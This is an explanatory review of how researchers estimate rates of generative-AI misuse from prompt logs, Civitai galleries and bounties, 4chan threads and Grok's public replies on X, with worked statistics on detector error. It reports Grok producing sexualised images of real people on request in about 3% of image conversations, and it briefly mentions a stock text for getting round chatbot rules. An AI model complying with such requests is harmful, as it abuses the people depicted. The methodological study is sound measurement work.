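# What public prompt and model-sharing datasets reveal about real demand for misuse of generative AI

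## What do prompt datasets and model hubs record?

Generative AI systems turn a user's instructions, or prompts, into text, images or video. Most prompts are seen only by the user and the company that runs the system, but a fair number are public. Some early image generators ran in open chat rooms, some websites publish users' images next to the prompts that produced them, and at least one chatbot answers requests publicly on a social network. Since 2022 researchers have gathered these public prompts, often with their outputs, into datasets called prompt corpora. Many compiled them to study how people write prompts or to train models on users' preferences. The corpora are also among the few sources outsiders can use to estimate a base rate of misuse, meaning the share of all requests (or users, images or models) in a stated population that falls in a given category.

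### From prompt to picture

Much of the data concerns Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone has been able to download since August 2022. *TWIGMA* (Chen and Zou, 2023) describes how it works. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers that captures its meaning. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from images, then starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by those numbers. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can produce many different pictures.

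*DIFFUSIONDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images generated from only 1.8 million distinct prompts, or roughly eight images per prompt. If people who want nudes retry more often than people who want landscapes, the share of sexual images will exceed the share of sexual prompts, though both figures are correct. Many generators also accept a negative prompt, which lists things to keep out of the picture, so the word "nude" in that field is a request to exclude nudity (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024, *Civiverse*).

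Users can also supply a photograph. An editing model can redraw one region, such as the clothing, and leave the face and background unchanged. Other models animate the photograph into a clip a few seconds long. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found both kinds of output on the anonymous forum 4chan. A model can draw a film star from the name alone if enough pictures of the star were in its training data, but it needs an uploaded photograph to depict someone who isn't famous, such as a classmate.

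### Hosted services and downloadable models

A hosted service, such as Midjourney or ChatGPT, runs on its owner's computers, so the owner sees every request and can refuse it or block the finished picture. This produces a complete log, but outsiders rarely get to read it. A downloadable model can be run at home by anyone who has the file. As Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand*, the developer then has no oversight and the user can leave the filters off. Home use produces no central log, so outsiders see only what people decide to share.

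The two main types of file are checkpoints and adapters. A checkpoint is a complete model that can generate images by itself. An adapter is a much smaller file that changes how a checkpoint behaves and does nothing without one. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which teaches an existing image model a new person, style or act. Ordinary retraining would adjust every entry in *W*, one of the large tables of numbers inside the checkpoint. LoRA training leaves *W* unchanged and learns two smaller tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a *B* of 1,000 by 8 and an *A* of 8 by 1,000 together hold 16,000. Hawkins and colleagues report that an adapter for one particular person can be made from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.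 A deepfake model is a model or adapter built to reproduce one identifiable person.

People share these files on model hubs, websites where users upload and download generative models. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) define hubs by third-party uploads, which excludes Midjourney but includes Hugging Face, a general-purpose hub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints on Civitai. Gorwa and Veale stress that hubs host tools, which are harder to moderate than pictures because one uploaded tool can keep producing pictures indefinitely.

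### What each kind of trace counts

**Prompt logs** come closest to recording what people typed. For DiffusionDB, Wang and colleagues downloaded the public channels of Stable Diffusion's official server on Discord, a chat service, where users typed a prompt and a bot replied with images. The users were early enthusiasts, and the server's rules forbade sexual and violent material, so the log shows what they requested in public, where they could get into trouble for breaking those rules. Researchers have collected video prompts the same way. *A Million-scale Real Prompt-Gallery Dataset for Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (2024) has 1.67 million distinct prompts from the Discord channels of Pika, a video generator, and *TIP-I2V* (Wang and Yang, 2025) adds over 1.7 million in which the user supplied a picture as well as text.

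**Galleries** hold only what users chose to show. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues collected 6.5 million images from Civitai, some made on the site and others uploaded from elsewhere. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) similarly draws on images from Artbreeder, an art-focused site. Chen and Zou searched Twitter for hashtags such as #aiart, which gave them images without the original prompts. Galleries can also be partly advertising. More than a third of the 4.9 million Civitai images kept in *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) came from adapter makers showing off their own adapters. *ImageGem* also dropped images whose prompts a classifier scored as probably unsafe, so an estimate of misuse based on the cleaned version would cover only what the filter let through.

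**Donated chatbot logs** record text conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, if they agreed to have their conversations released. *Trust No Bot* (2024) and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warn that such an offer may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. The collection has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge unexplained spikes in the later months and discards everything from September 2024 on.

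Model hubs record uploads, downloads, and any tags added by the uploader or the site. Hawkins and colleagues found deepfake models through Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, and Wagner and Cetinic found them through its "person of interest" flag. Download counts measure only file transfers, and a model downloaded once may be used to make no pictures or thousands.

Paid requests are rarer and more explicit. On Civitai, a user could post a bounty, a public request offering payment for a model or image in a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand units. Other users then competed to fill it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected all the public bounties, many of which asked for an adapter rather than an image. On 4chan, which Cui and colleagues studied, people make similar requests and others fill them for free.

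**Public replies by a chatbot** are the newest kind of record. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can prompt the chatbot Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled these exchanges at random times over five weeks, then kept those in which Grok had produced an image.

The main sources compare as follows.

| Source | Period | Unit counted | Moderation in force | Size |
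|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's Discord | Aug 2022 | Prompts and their images | Ban on NSFW material, automatic blurring, human moderators | 1.8 million prompts, 14 million images |
| Chen and Zou, Twitter | Jan 2021–Mar 2023 | Images under AI-art hashtags | Twitter's rules; deleted images missing | 805,650 images |
| Zheng and colleagues, Artbreeder | Jul 2022–May 2024 | Images with prompts | Compilers attached NSFW and toxicity scores for later filtering | 6.8 million images, 95,000 users |
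| De Rosa Palmini and colleagues, Civitai | Oct 2023–Apr 2024 | Posted images | Sexual images allowed and rated; explicit images of real people banned | 6.5 million images |
| Wagner and Cetinic, Civitai | Nov 2022–Dec 2024 | Posted images; models | As above | 40.6 million images, 231,252 models |
| Guo and colleagues, Civitai | Sep 2023–Jan 2025 | Images made with LoRA adapters | As above, plus the compilers' own filter | 4.9 million images after filtering |
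| Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai and Hugging Face | From Nov 2022 | Models and downloads | Both hubs' terms ban sexual images of real people without consent | 15,349 models labelled by hand, plus all those tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Civitai | Oct 2023–Jan 2025 | Bounties | As for other Civitai data | 4,847 bounties |
| Zhao and colleagues, free chatbot | Apr 2023–May 2024 | Conversations | The models' own refusals; explicit chats tagged | 1,039,785 conversations |
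| Cui and colleagues, 4chan | Jan–Mar 2026 | Threads, posts and files | Adult board with no explicit limit on whom users target | 3,661 threads, 49,874 files |
| Fontana and colleagues, Grok on X | Feb–Mar 2026 | Conversations | Grok's safeguards; removals by X | 2,039,067 conversations, 51,477 with a generated image |

All the Civitai datasets predate May 2025, when, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026), the site removed its models of real people.

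### Why "NSFW" is not a measure of misuse

Three different things are often put under one heading. Lawful sexual content consists mostly of pictures of imaginary adults, which are legal to make in many countries. Sexual imagery of children is not part of this group.

Likeness abuse means making sexualised, degrading or deceptive images of an identifiable real person without their consent. Its best-known form is non-consensual intimate imagery, which covers sexual or intimate images of a real person made or shared without their consent. (Abbreviations in the research literature include NCII, NSII and SNEACI.) Datasets don't record consent, so researchers infer its absence from the setting. "Deepfake" is a looser term. Ghosh and colleagues apply it to any bounty for images of a real person, clothed or not, and an adapter used only for harmless portraits of an actor still counts as a deepfake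 model.

Hateful or extremist imagery attacks people for belonging to a group, or promotes a movement that does. It need not involve sex or any identifiable person. Model hubs can also host tools for producing hateful content. Gorwa and Veale describe GPT-4chan, a text model that a YouTuber trained on over 130 million posts from 4chan's far-right politics board and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. The company hesitated for some days before blocking it.

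NSFW ("not safe for work") is a label platforms use for sexual, and sometimes violent, material, most of it lawful. Sources define it differently. Chen and Zou include offensive and violent topics. On Civitai's scale, which runs from PG to XXX, an R rating can mean partial nudity or graphic violence. Ghosh and colleagues count content rated R or higher. When comparing pictures of women with pictures of men, Wagner and Cetinic count everything above PG, including revealing clothes and light gore. DiffusionDB blends categories the most. Its NSFW score for a prompt is the higher of two probabilities, that the text is toxic and that it is sexually explicit, so a racial slur and a request for a nude can get the same score.

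The NSFW label also misses a lot of abuse. An edit that puts a stranger's photograph into a swimsuit might be rated only PG-13. A convincing fake of a politician in handcuffs would pass as safe for work, and so would many racist cartoons. Wang and colleagues did find prompts for that sort of political fake. Cui and colleagues started with an NSFW detector but needed further detectors, each with its own errors, to tell synthetic images from real photographs. They relied on the forum's purpose to conclude that the people in the pictures were real.

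### Demand, supply, output and harm

A study that counts demand, supply, output or harm has not counted the other three. Suppose someone posts a bounty for an adapter that reproduces a particular actress, which is demand. Another user trains the adapter and uploads it, which is supply. Several hundred people download it, and some of them make pictures at home, which are output. If one of the pictures reaches the actress, her employer or her children, it causes harm. These quantities have no fixed ratio to one another, so a count of one can't be converted into a count of another.

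Prompt logs are the best evidence of demand, including demand that a service declined to meet. For example, when Stable Diffusion's filter blurred a picture on Discord, the prompt stayed in the log. Bounties show what people are willing to pay for, although Ghosh and colleagues caution that their labels capture what a request permits, not what the requester intended. Uploads to a hub show supply, while downloads are evidence of demand for the tool and only indirect evidence of what people did with it. Galleries show only the output that users selected. Forums contain several of these kinds of evidence, and the counts can differ a lot. *It Takes a Forum* sorted 282,154 posts on 4chan and found 9,780 by people asking for material and 80,856 by people generating it, with some overlap.

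Fontana and colleagues explain that making a sexual fake used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere. Each step left its trace, if any, in a different place. With Grok, a single public reply does all four, so one record contains the request, the output and its publication. The researchers labelled separately whether the user had asked for abusive imagery and whether Grok had complied. But they kept only conversations with a generated image, which excludes requests that Grok refused without producing one. The data therefore measure output better than total demand.

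Harm is the hardest thing to measure with these datasets. A count of images does not distinguish a picture that stayed on one hard drive from one that circulated around a school. Publication on X shows that strangers could see an image immediately, but learning what happened to the person in it requires interviews. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews by McGlynn and colleagues with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, a wider category that includes real photographs. The interviews pointed to isolation and ruptured social lives that went well beyond the immediate distress.

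## How is a rate of misuse estimated, and how wrong can it be?

Researchers estimate the rate of misuse because 1.8 million prompts are too many to read. They decide what to count, take a sample, run software that flags likely cases, check some of the results by hand, correct the total for the software's mistakes, and report a percentage. Choices at each step can change that percentage, sometimes severalfold.

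### Choosing the unit

In their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one. These made up 3.05% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, but 0.075% of all the conversations they collected, since most involved no generated picture. The 839 users responsible were 4.2% of the 19,998 who had asked Grok for an image. All three percentages are correct, but a company deciding whether its image tool needs a better filter would want the 3.05%. The share of users tends to rise the longer researchers collect data, even if nobody's behaviour changes, because a user who makes one abusive request stays in the count.

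Repeated messages also affect the estimated rate. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that 37.4% of flagged messages in a set of chatbot logs were exact copies of an earlier flagged message. Of these copies, 191 were of one stock text for getting round a chatbot's rules. An analyst should keep the copies to measure how much abusive traffic a service handles, but drop them to study the variety of abusive requests.

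Platforms often count views instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest weights each item by the number of times users saw it that day, so a picture nobody saw doesn't count. This is a good measure of exposure, but it would be a poor measure of demand, because a request is evidence of demand even if only one person ever sees it.

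### Drawing the sample

Fontana and colleagues had no access to X's internal records, so they set up ten accounts that visited the public page of Grok's replies at random times, making up to about 3,000 requests a day in total. Each request returned roughly the twenty latest conversations. The result is close to a random sample of Grok's public replies, but it slightly overrepresents quiet hours, when twenty conversations cover a longer stretch of time. That would bias the estimate only if abuse was more or less common in quiet hours than in busy ones.

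Missing images are a bigger concern. When the researchers ran their detector, they could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 of the 51,477 image conversations, probably because users or X had deleted them. The rate would be 2.96% if none of those conversations was abusive and 5.8% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but an image that someone took down is more likely than average to have been abusive.

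When a category is rare, a plain random sample is also inefficient, because people must label thousands of harmless items to find a handful of real cases. Pinterest samples items more often if its software rates them as risky, then gives each of those items less weight in the total to compensate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a simpler version, in which everything is sorted into bands by the software's score, people label a random sample from each band, and the results are weighted by the size of each band. Because the software affects only which items people label, and not the labels themselves, bad software makes this kind of estimate noisier but can't bias it.

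### Flagging, and deciding what counts

The flagging tool may be a list of keywords, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model with written instructions. Different tools often flag different messages. In the donated chatbot logs in *WildChat*, the open-source classifier Detoxify flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both tools flagged only 3.73% of messages, while at least one flagged 10.46%. *ShareChat* (2025) ran the same two tools on conversations from five chatbot platforms and again found substantial differences.

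Studies that use the same tool can still choose different cut-offs. Detoxify produces a score between 0 and 1, and *ShareChat* followed *WildChat* in treating anything above 0.1 as toxic. Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 when they ran Detoxify on the prompts in DiffusionDB.

Some of this disagreement is error, and some arises because the tools are designed to detect different things. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* compared a keyword list for abuse aimed at the chatbot with the harassment categories of a moderation tool. The list flagged 31,755 messages, of which only 3,240 also had a harassment flag. Of the messages that only the moderation tool flagged, about 8% were attacks on the chatbot. Many were requests for racist jokes or stories, which are toxic but don't attack the chatbot. Among messages that both tools flagged, the share of attacks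 rose to 35%, so most of those messages still weren't abuse of the chatbot.

Civitai's bounties show how much the definition alone can change a result. Ghosh and colleagues labelled a bounty NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher. For comparison, they also ran the images through OpenAI's moderation tool, which could assess only the 4,704 of 4,847 bounties that had an image. Their counts give five different answers for nearly the same set of bounties.

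| Rule for calling a bounty NSFW | Share of bounties |
|---|---|
| Civitai rated at least one image XXX | 17% |
| OpenAI's tool flagged at least one image as sexual | 23% |
| OpenAI's tool flagged at least one image as sexual, violent or showing self-harm | 31% |
| Civitai rated at least one image R or higher | 43% |
| As in the row above, or the title or description asked for explicit material | 48% |

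Civitai's R-or-higher rule and OpenAI's tool agreed on 77% of bounties, but two labellers who applied the NSFW label equally often at random would agree on about 53%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.52. That is moderate on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than random and 1 means perfect agreement. Treating R-rated bounties as safe raised kappa to 0.63 and raw agreement to 84%, so a good part of the disagreement concerned partial nudity and R-level violence, on which reasonable people would expect to differ.

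### Precision, recall and the correction

Precision and recall measure a detector's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the detector flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

Together they allow a correction. Consider the items that the detector flagged correctly, as a share of the whole dataset. Starting from the flags, that share is the flagged share times precision. Starting from the true cases, it is the true share times recall. The two must be equal, so

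true share = flagged share × precision / recall

If a detector flags 10% of prompts with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8, the true share of misuse is 10% × 0.5 / 0.8, or 6.25%.

Epidemiologists use an equivalent formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive from two properties of a medical test. Sensitivity is another word for recall. Specificity is the share of items outside the category that the test correctly leaves alone. Flags come from true cases that the test catches and from false alarms among everything else:

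flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Both formulas give the same answer if their inputs come from the same data, but the epidemiologists' version makes it easier to see why rare categories are hard to estimate. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation that makes up 0.1% of what users see. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless material, about half of its flags will be false, because there is so much more harmless material. Recall has a much milder effect, because a detector that misses a tenth of the true cases lowers the count of true cases by a tenth, however rare they are.

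The correction also adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the specificity came from tests on only 32 uninfected people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem when language models do the labelling. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the result.

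### DiffusionDB's detectors

Unlike most compilers of prompt corpora, Wang and colleagues published what this calculation requires. To test their two detectors, they hand-labelled 2,000 prompts and 5,000 images from the moderated Discord server.

The prompt detector had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.67. Dividing precision by recall gives about 0.54, so the true share of NSFW prompts is about 54% of the flagged share, and counting flags alone would nearly double the estimate.

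The image detector had a precision of 0.315 and a recall of 0.304, so more than two thirds of its flags were wrong and it missed about 70% of the NSFW images. These errors happen to nearly cancel. The ratio of precision to recall is 1.04, which means the number of flagged images is close to the true number of NSFW images. A researcher could therefore use the detector to estimate the total, but using it to clean the dataset would remove mostly harmless pictures and keep most of the NSFW ones.

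Those recall figures needed adjusting for how the items were sampled. Because flagged items were scarce, Wang and colleagues made each hand-labelled sample half flagged and half unflagged. The published figures imply that the annotators found about 360 true cases among 1,000 flagged prompts and about 16 among 1,000 unflagged ones, so recall within the sample was 360 out of 376, or 0.96. In the full dataset, unflagged prompts outnumber flagged ones by about 11 to 1, so those 16 misses stand for roughly 180, and recall is 360 out of 540, or 0.67. For images, where the ratio was about 80 to 1, recall fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Precision needs no adjustment, since it concerns only the flagged items.

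Medical researchers call this verification bias. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give an example with 100 flagged patients and 1,000 unflagged ones. A check of 50 from each group finds three missed cases among the unflagged patients. Recall is 0.94 in the checked sample but 0.62 when the results are scaled up to the full groups, because three misses in 50 imply about 60 in 1,000.

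The ratio of 11 to 1 also implies that the detector flagged about 8% of prompts, a figure Wang and colleagues don't report directly. That makes the true share about 4.5%, though chance variation in those 16 misses alone could put it anywhere from about 3.8% to 5.4%. For images, the same reasoning gives a true share of about 1.3%.

The gap between 4.5% and 1.3% may reflect blurred images as well as the change of unit from distinct prompts to images. The prompts for the blurred images stayed readable. Wang and colleagues gave these images a score that counts as flagged, and they don't explain how their annotators labelled an image nobody could make out. Those labels could have lowered both the image detector's precision and the estimated share.

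### How many cases did the Grok study miss?

Fontana and colleagues dealt with precision more directly. A language model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which the user had requested abusive imagery and Grok had complied. One annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 58%. Because this review removed the false positives, the count needs no correction for precision, although another annotator might have judged some conversations differently. When three annotators independently labelled a test set of 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial (a kappa of about 0.73). They disagreed, for instance, over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate.

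The test set contained 100 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones, the same even split as DiffusionDB's. The researchers report that Qwen3.5 had a recall of 0.983 for Grok's compliance, and they conclude that the cases it missed are "likely limited". But they calculated that recall on the test set without reweighting, and it is consistent with 58 cases caught and one missed.

There were 47,398 unflagged conversations, so one miss in a sample of 100 implies about 474 missed conversations. Adding those to the 1,526 makes 2,000 cases, or 4.0% of image conversations, and lowers recall to about 0.76. But an estimate based on a single miss is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for one in 100 runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, or from 12 to about 2,580 missed conversations. The true rate could therefore be as low as 3.1% or as high as 8.2%, and this range doesn't account for the vanished pictures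 or any mistakes by the annotator.

The paper gives a range of 2.94% to 3.05%. The lower figure leaves out 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture and so may have consented. The range therefore isn't a margin of error, and the published 3.05% is better read as a minimum, provided the annotator was right about the requests they confirmed.

Checking more unflagged conversations would have narrowed the range considerably. If a check of 1,000 had found ten misses, for example, the range would have been about 3.5% to 4.8%. Fontana and colleagues hand-labelled few conversations to protect annotators from disturbing material. That is a good reason to limit the review of flagged conversations, but a weaker one for unflagged conversations, since nearly all of them would have been harmless.

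### Borrowing error rates from another dataset

Researchers may want to reuse a detector's published error rates on new data because hand-labelling is slow and unpleasant. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that this works only if some property of the detector stays the same across datasets, and that the estimated rate depends heavily on which property researchers assume is stable.

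Suppose that DiffusionDB's prompt detector flags 40% of the prompts on a less restricted site. If it still catches 67% of true cases and wrongly flags the same fraction of harmless prompts (about 5.6%, from the figures above), the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of 56%. If instead 36% of flagged prompts and 1.6% of unflagged ones are still true cases, the true share is 15%. On a site where the detector flagged only 5% of prompts, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative number, while the second assumption would give 3.4%.

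Wu and Resnick describe when each assumption is more plausible. If people who want NSFW pictures word their prompts the same way on both sites, but one site has more of them, the detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate should carry over. A flag is then more likely to be correct on the site with more of these users, because a larger share of its flagged prompts will actually be NSFW. If the sites also differ in vocabulary, neither assumption is safe. Choosing the wrong assumption causes less error when the detector is more accurate, but this one is far from accurate.

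Checking 100 randomly chosen flags by hand would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the true share on the imaginary site. If the share is 56%, about 94 of those flags should be correct, and if it is 15%, about 36 should be.

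## How often do people ask for sexual content?

The share of sexual content in the public datasets depends heavily on the platform, ranging from under 1% of prompts on strictly moderated image generators to about 80% of the pictures people posted on Civitai in late 2024. These percentages count NSFW material, most of it lawful, so they don't measure the rate of abuse. The image and video collections had all ended by January 2025, so they reflect older generators and, in Civitai's case, older rules.

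### Services that forbid it

The best comparison across services comes from Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024). In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, they ran OpenAI's moderation tool on roughly 1.5 million prompts each from Civitai, DiffusionDB (Stable Diffusion's Discord server in August 2022) and JourneyDB (Midjourney prompts). The tool scores each prompt from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.53 count as NSFW. It flagged 27% of the Civitai prompts. For the other two services, the paper gives average scores, which were 0.005 on Stable Diffusion's server and 0.007 on Midjourney, compared with 0.286 on Civitai.

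Those averages put a ceiling on the missing shares. On Stable Diffusion's server, the flagged prompts had an average score of 0.771. If they made up a fraction *p* of all prompts, they alone added *p* × 0.771 to the overall average. The other prompts can't have added less than zero, so

*p* ≤ 0.005 / 0.771, or about 0.65%

Allowing for rounding in the published averages, the share flagged was at most about 0.7% for the server and 0.9% for Midjourney. The same calculation gives a maximum of 35% for Civitai, consistent with the 27% that the tool flagged there. At the same cut-off, the tool therefore flagged a share at least thirty times as large on Civitai as on either of the other two.

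I would trust that ratio more than the levels.

DiffusionDB's hand-labelled sample implied that about 4.5% of its prompts were NSFW, more than six times the upper limit from OpenAI's tool for the same server. Wang and colleagues suspected that their annotators and their own detector had used different definitions of "NSFW", and the annotators' definition may also differ from that of OpenAI's tool. OpenAI uses the tool to screen messages to ChatGPT, and it may miss nudity that a prompt describes in terms from painting or photography.

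All of these rates were also measured under a ban on sexual content. A low share of requests on a public Discord server, with moderators watching, shows how often people asked there, but it is much weaker evidence of how many wanted to.

The same problem is worse for video prompts. In *VidProM*, Wang and Yang (2024) ran the Detoxify classifier on 1.67 million Pika prompts from July 2023 to February 2024. Fewer than 0.5% scored above 0.2. (Detoxify gives six scores, for things like threats and sexual explicitness. If the 0.5% applies to each score separately, the share above 0.2 on at least one could be higher, but still below 3%.) Pika's channels automatically reject NSFW prompts, and Wang and Yang then dropped every prompt without a finished video, because Pika might have blocked it or the user might have hidden it. The 0.5% therefore mostly measures what got through Pika's filter.

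Wang and Yang later built TIP-I2V, a dataset of 1.7 million prompts from Pika users who supplied a picture to animate between July 2023 and October 2024. A text detector is of little use here because the text only describes the motion. A typical prompt, "the hair and body movement, dancing", could accompany a family photo or a nude. The researchers therefore ran Detoxify on the text and a separate NSFW detector on the picture, which they took from the first frame of the finished video because they had no access to the original uploads. Requests that Pika refused are missing here too.

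### Twitter and Artbreeder

The evidence from two galleries with looser rules is suggestive but doesn't give a clear percentage. Chen and Zou sorted their 800,000 Twitter images, posted between January 2021 and March 2023, into ten groups by visual similarity. Two groups consisted mainly of NSFW images, mostly explicit images of women, and one of these groups made up a steadily growing share of the total. The groups differ in size, so two groups out of ten doesn't mean that 20% of the images were NSFW.

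The Twitter images overlapped heavily with those in DiffusionDB, which came from a moderated server. The exception was a dense cluster of Twitter images, many of them anime-style and NSFW, that had no counterpart in DiffusionDB. Many of the most-liked images on Twitter were also of this kind. People used some of the same generators in both places, so the rules and the audience probably account for much of the difference.

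Zheng and colleagues ran the same image detector on 6.8 million Artbreeder images from July 2022 to May 2024 and describe the amount of potentially NSFW content as substantial. Both teams plotted the detector's scores as a curve, and the Artbreeder dataset includes the scores, so other researchers can choose their own cut-off. They should label a sample by hand before choosing one, because most of the flags from DiffusionDB's image detector were wrong and this detector may be no more accurate.

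### Three answers for one site

Civitai has by far the most data on sexual content because it allowed sexual images and rated them. Researchers have measured nearly the same Civitai images in three ways, which shows how much the method affects the results.

| What counts as NSFW, Civitai up to late 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one tag from an NSFW theme (Wei and colleagues) | 72% of images |
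| A Civitai rating above PG (Wagner and Cetinic) | 52% of images |
| A prompt score above 0.53 on OpenAI's tool (Wei and colleagues) | 27% of prompts |
| A prompt score above 0.9 on the same tool (Wei and colleagues) | 11% of prompts |

For the first row, Wei and colleagues collected the metadata of all 2.74 million images on the site up to 15 December 2023. They had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common image tags into themes, then corrected the result by hand. The NSFW theme included the tag "sexy attire", so a picture of someone in a swimsuit could count as NSFW.

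The second row comes from adding up Wagner and Cetinic's monthly counts from November 2022 to November 2023, which cover 2.82 million images. The last two rows cover only the 1.5 million images that came with a prompt. They differ from each other because 39% of the flagged prompts scored above 0.9, so a stricter cut-off would have reduced the share from 27% to 11%. (The 27% is itself slightly uncertain. The paper's own count of flagged prompts, divided by its own total, gives 26%.)

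Different definitions explain much of the gap between 72% and 27%, but people may also get nudity they didn't ask for. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of NSFW images came from models that nobody had labelled as NSFW, and that only 42% of those images had a prompt the tool flagged. Some of the other 58% will be mild images or have explicit prompts that the tool missed. A small experiment by Wagner and Cetinic suggests that models can also add nudity unprompted. They gave Civitai's ten most downloaded checkpoints only the word "woman", then only the word "man", with the same settings and random starting noise. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes.

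One picture per word per model is thin evidence, but it shows that an NSFW picture isn't always the result of an NSFW request. The 27% is therefore probably closer than the 72% to how often people ask for sexual content. It can still miss people who pick a checkpoint because it draws nudes, since they don't need to mention nudity in the prompt.

Among users who had posted at least three images, 95% had posted at least one with an NSFW tag, and 30% had posted only images with such tags. The 30% figure is more informative because the tags are so broad.

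Guo and colleagues provide a fourth measurement, for images made with LoRA adapters between September 2023 and January 2025. They removed images whose prompts scored above 0.2 on Detoxify, the same cut-off that Wang and Yang used for Pika. This reduced the number of distinct prompts by 2.7%, from 2.98 million to 2.90 million, and the number of images by 13%, from 5.66 million to 4.92 million.

If the filter accounts for the whole 13%, each removed prompt had produced about nine images, compared with fewer than two for each prompt that stayed. People may well retry sexual prompts more often than others. But the cleaned set also excludes images that had no recorded prompt or were no longer online in March 2025, which could account for part of the 13%. The 2.7% is therefore safer to use. At face value, it is more than five times Pika's figure on the same classifier and cut-off, but far smaller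 than the share of images that Civitai rated above PG in those years. Detoxify was trained to recognise toxic text, and a prompt that lists body features and camera settings doesn't read like an insult or a threat.

### From 41% to 80%

The best-known finding about Civitai is that NSFW images made up a growing share of uploads. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues report a rise from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Wagner and Cetinic cover a longer period and report a rise from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

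These two studies are not independent. They share two authors, and their image totals match exactly for four consecutive months, so the later study evidently builds on the earlier data. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues say they counted images rated above PG-13, whereas Wagner and Cetinic say they counted everything above PG, which includes PG-13. The monthly shares are almost identical, though, so both series almost certainly include PG-13.

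Civitai loosely followed film ratings, so the 80% is the share of images that it considered unsuitable for some children. The share of explicit images must be lower, but we can't tell how much lower because the monthly counts combine the four higher ratings.

The rise was also less steady than the two end points suggest.

| Month | Images rated PG | Images rated above PG | Share above PG |
|---|---|---|---|
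| November 2022 | 3,032 | 419 | 12% |
| January 2023 | 15,738 | 11,051 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 32,009 | 33,907 | 51% |
| October 2023 | 173,400 | 215,200 | 55% |
| January 2024 | 338,443 | 478,818 | 59% |
| April 2024 | 501,848 | 1,352,812 | 73% |
| June 2024 | 609,531 | 2,358,802 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 1,134,109 | 4,405,664 | 80% |

In January 2023 the site received fewer than 900 images a day, so the 41% comes from a small group of early users. The share stayed between 45% and 52% from February to September 2023. Most of the later increase came between October 2023 and June 2024. After that the share hardly changed, even though the site nearly doubled in size again.

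### Growing demand, or people gathering in one place?

This rise could mean that people came to want more sexual images, or that people who already wanted them gathered on a site that allowed them. In the second case, the site's share can rise without any change in total demand. Suppose a strict service receives 1,000 requests and a permissive one receives 100, and 50 requests to each are sexual. If the strict service starts refusing sexual requests and those 50 move to the permissive one, the permissive service's share rises from 50% to 67% and the strict one's drops to zero, but 100 of the 1,100 total requests are still sexual.

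Civitai probably has a high level of requests for sexual content mostly because people who want it gather there. The thirtyfold difference between Civitai's users and Midjourney's must mean that the two sites attract different people, or that the same people behave very differently under different rules.

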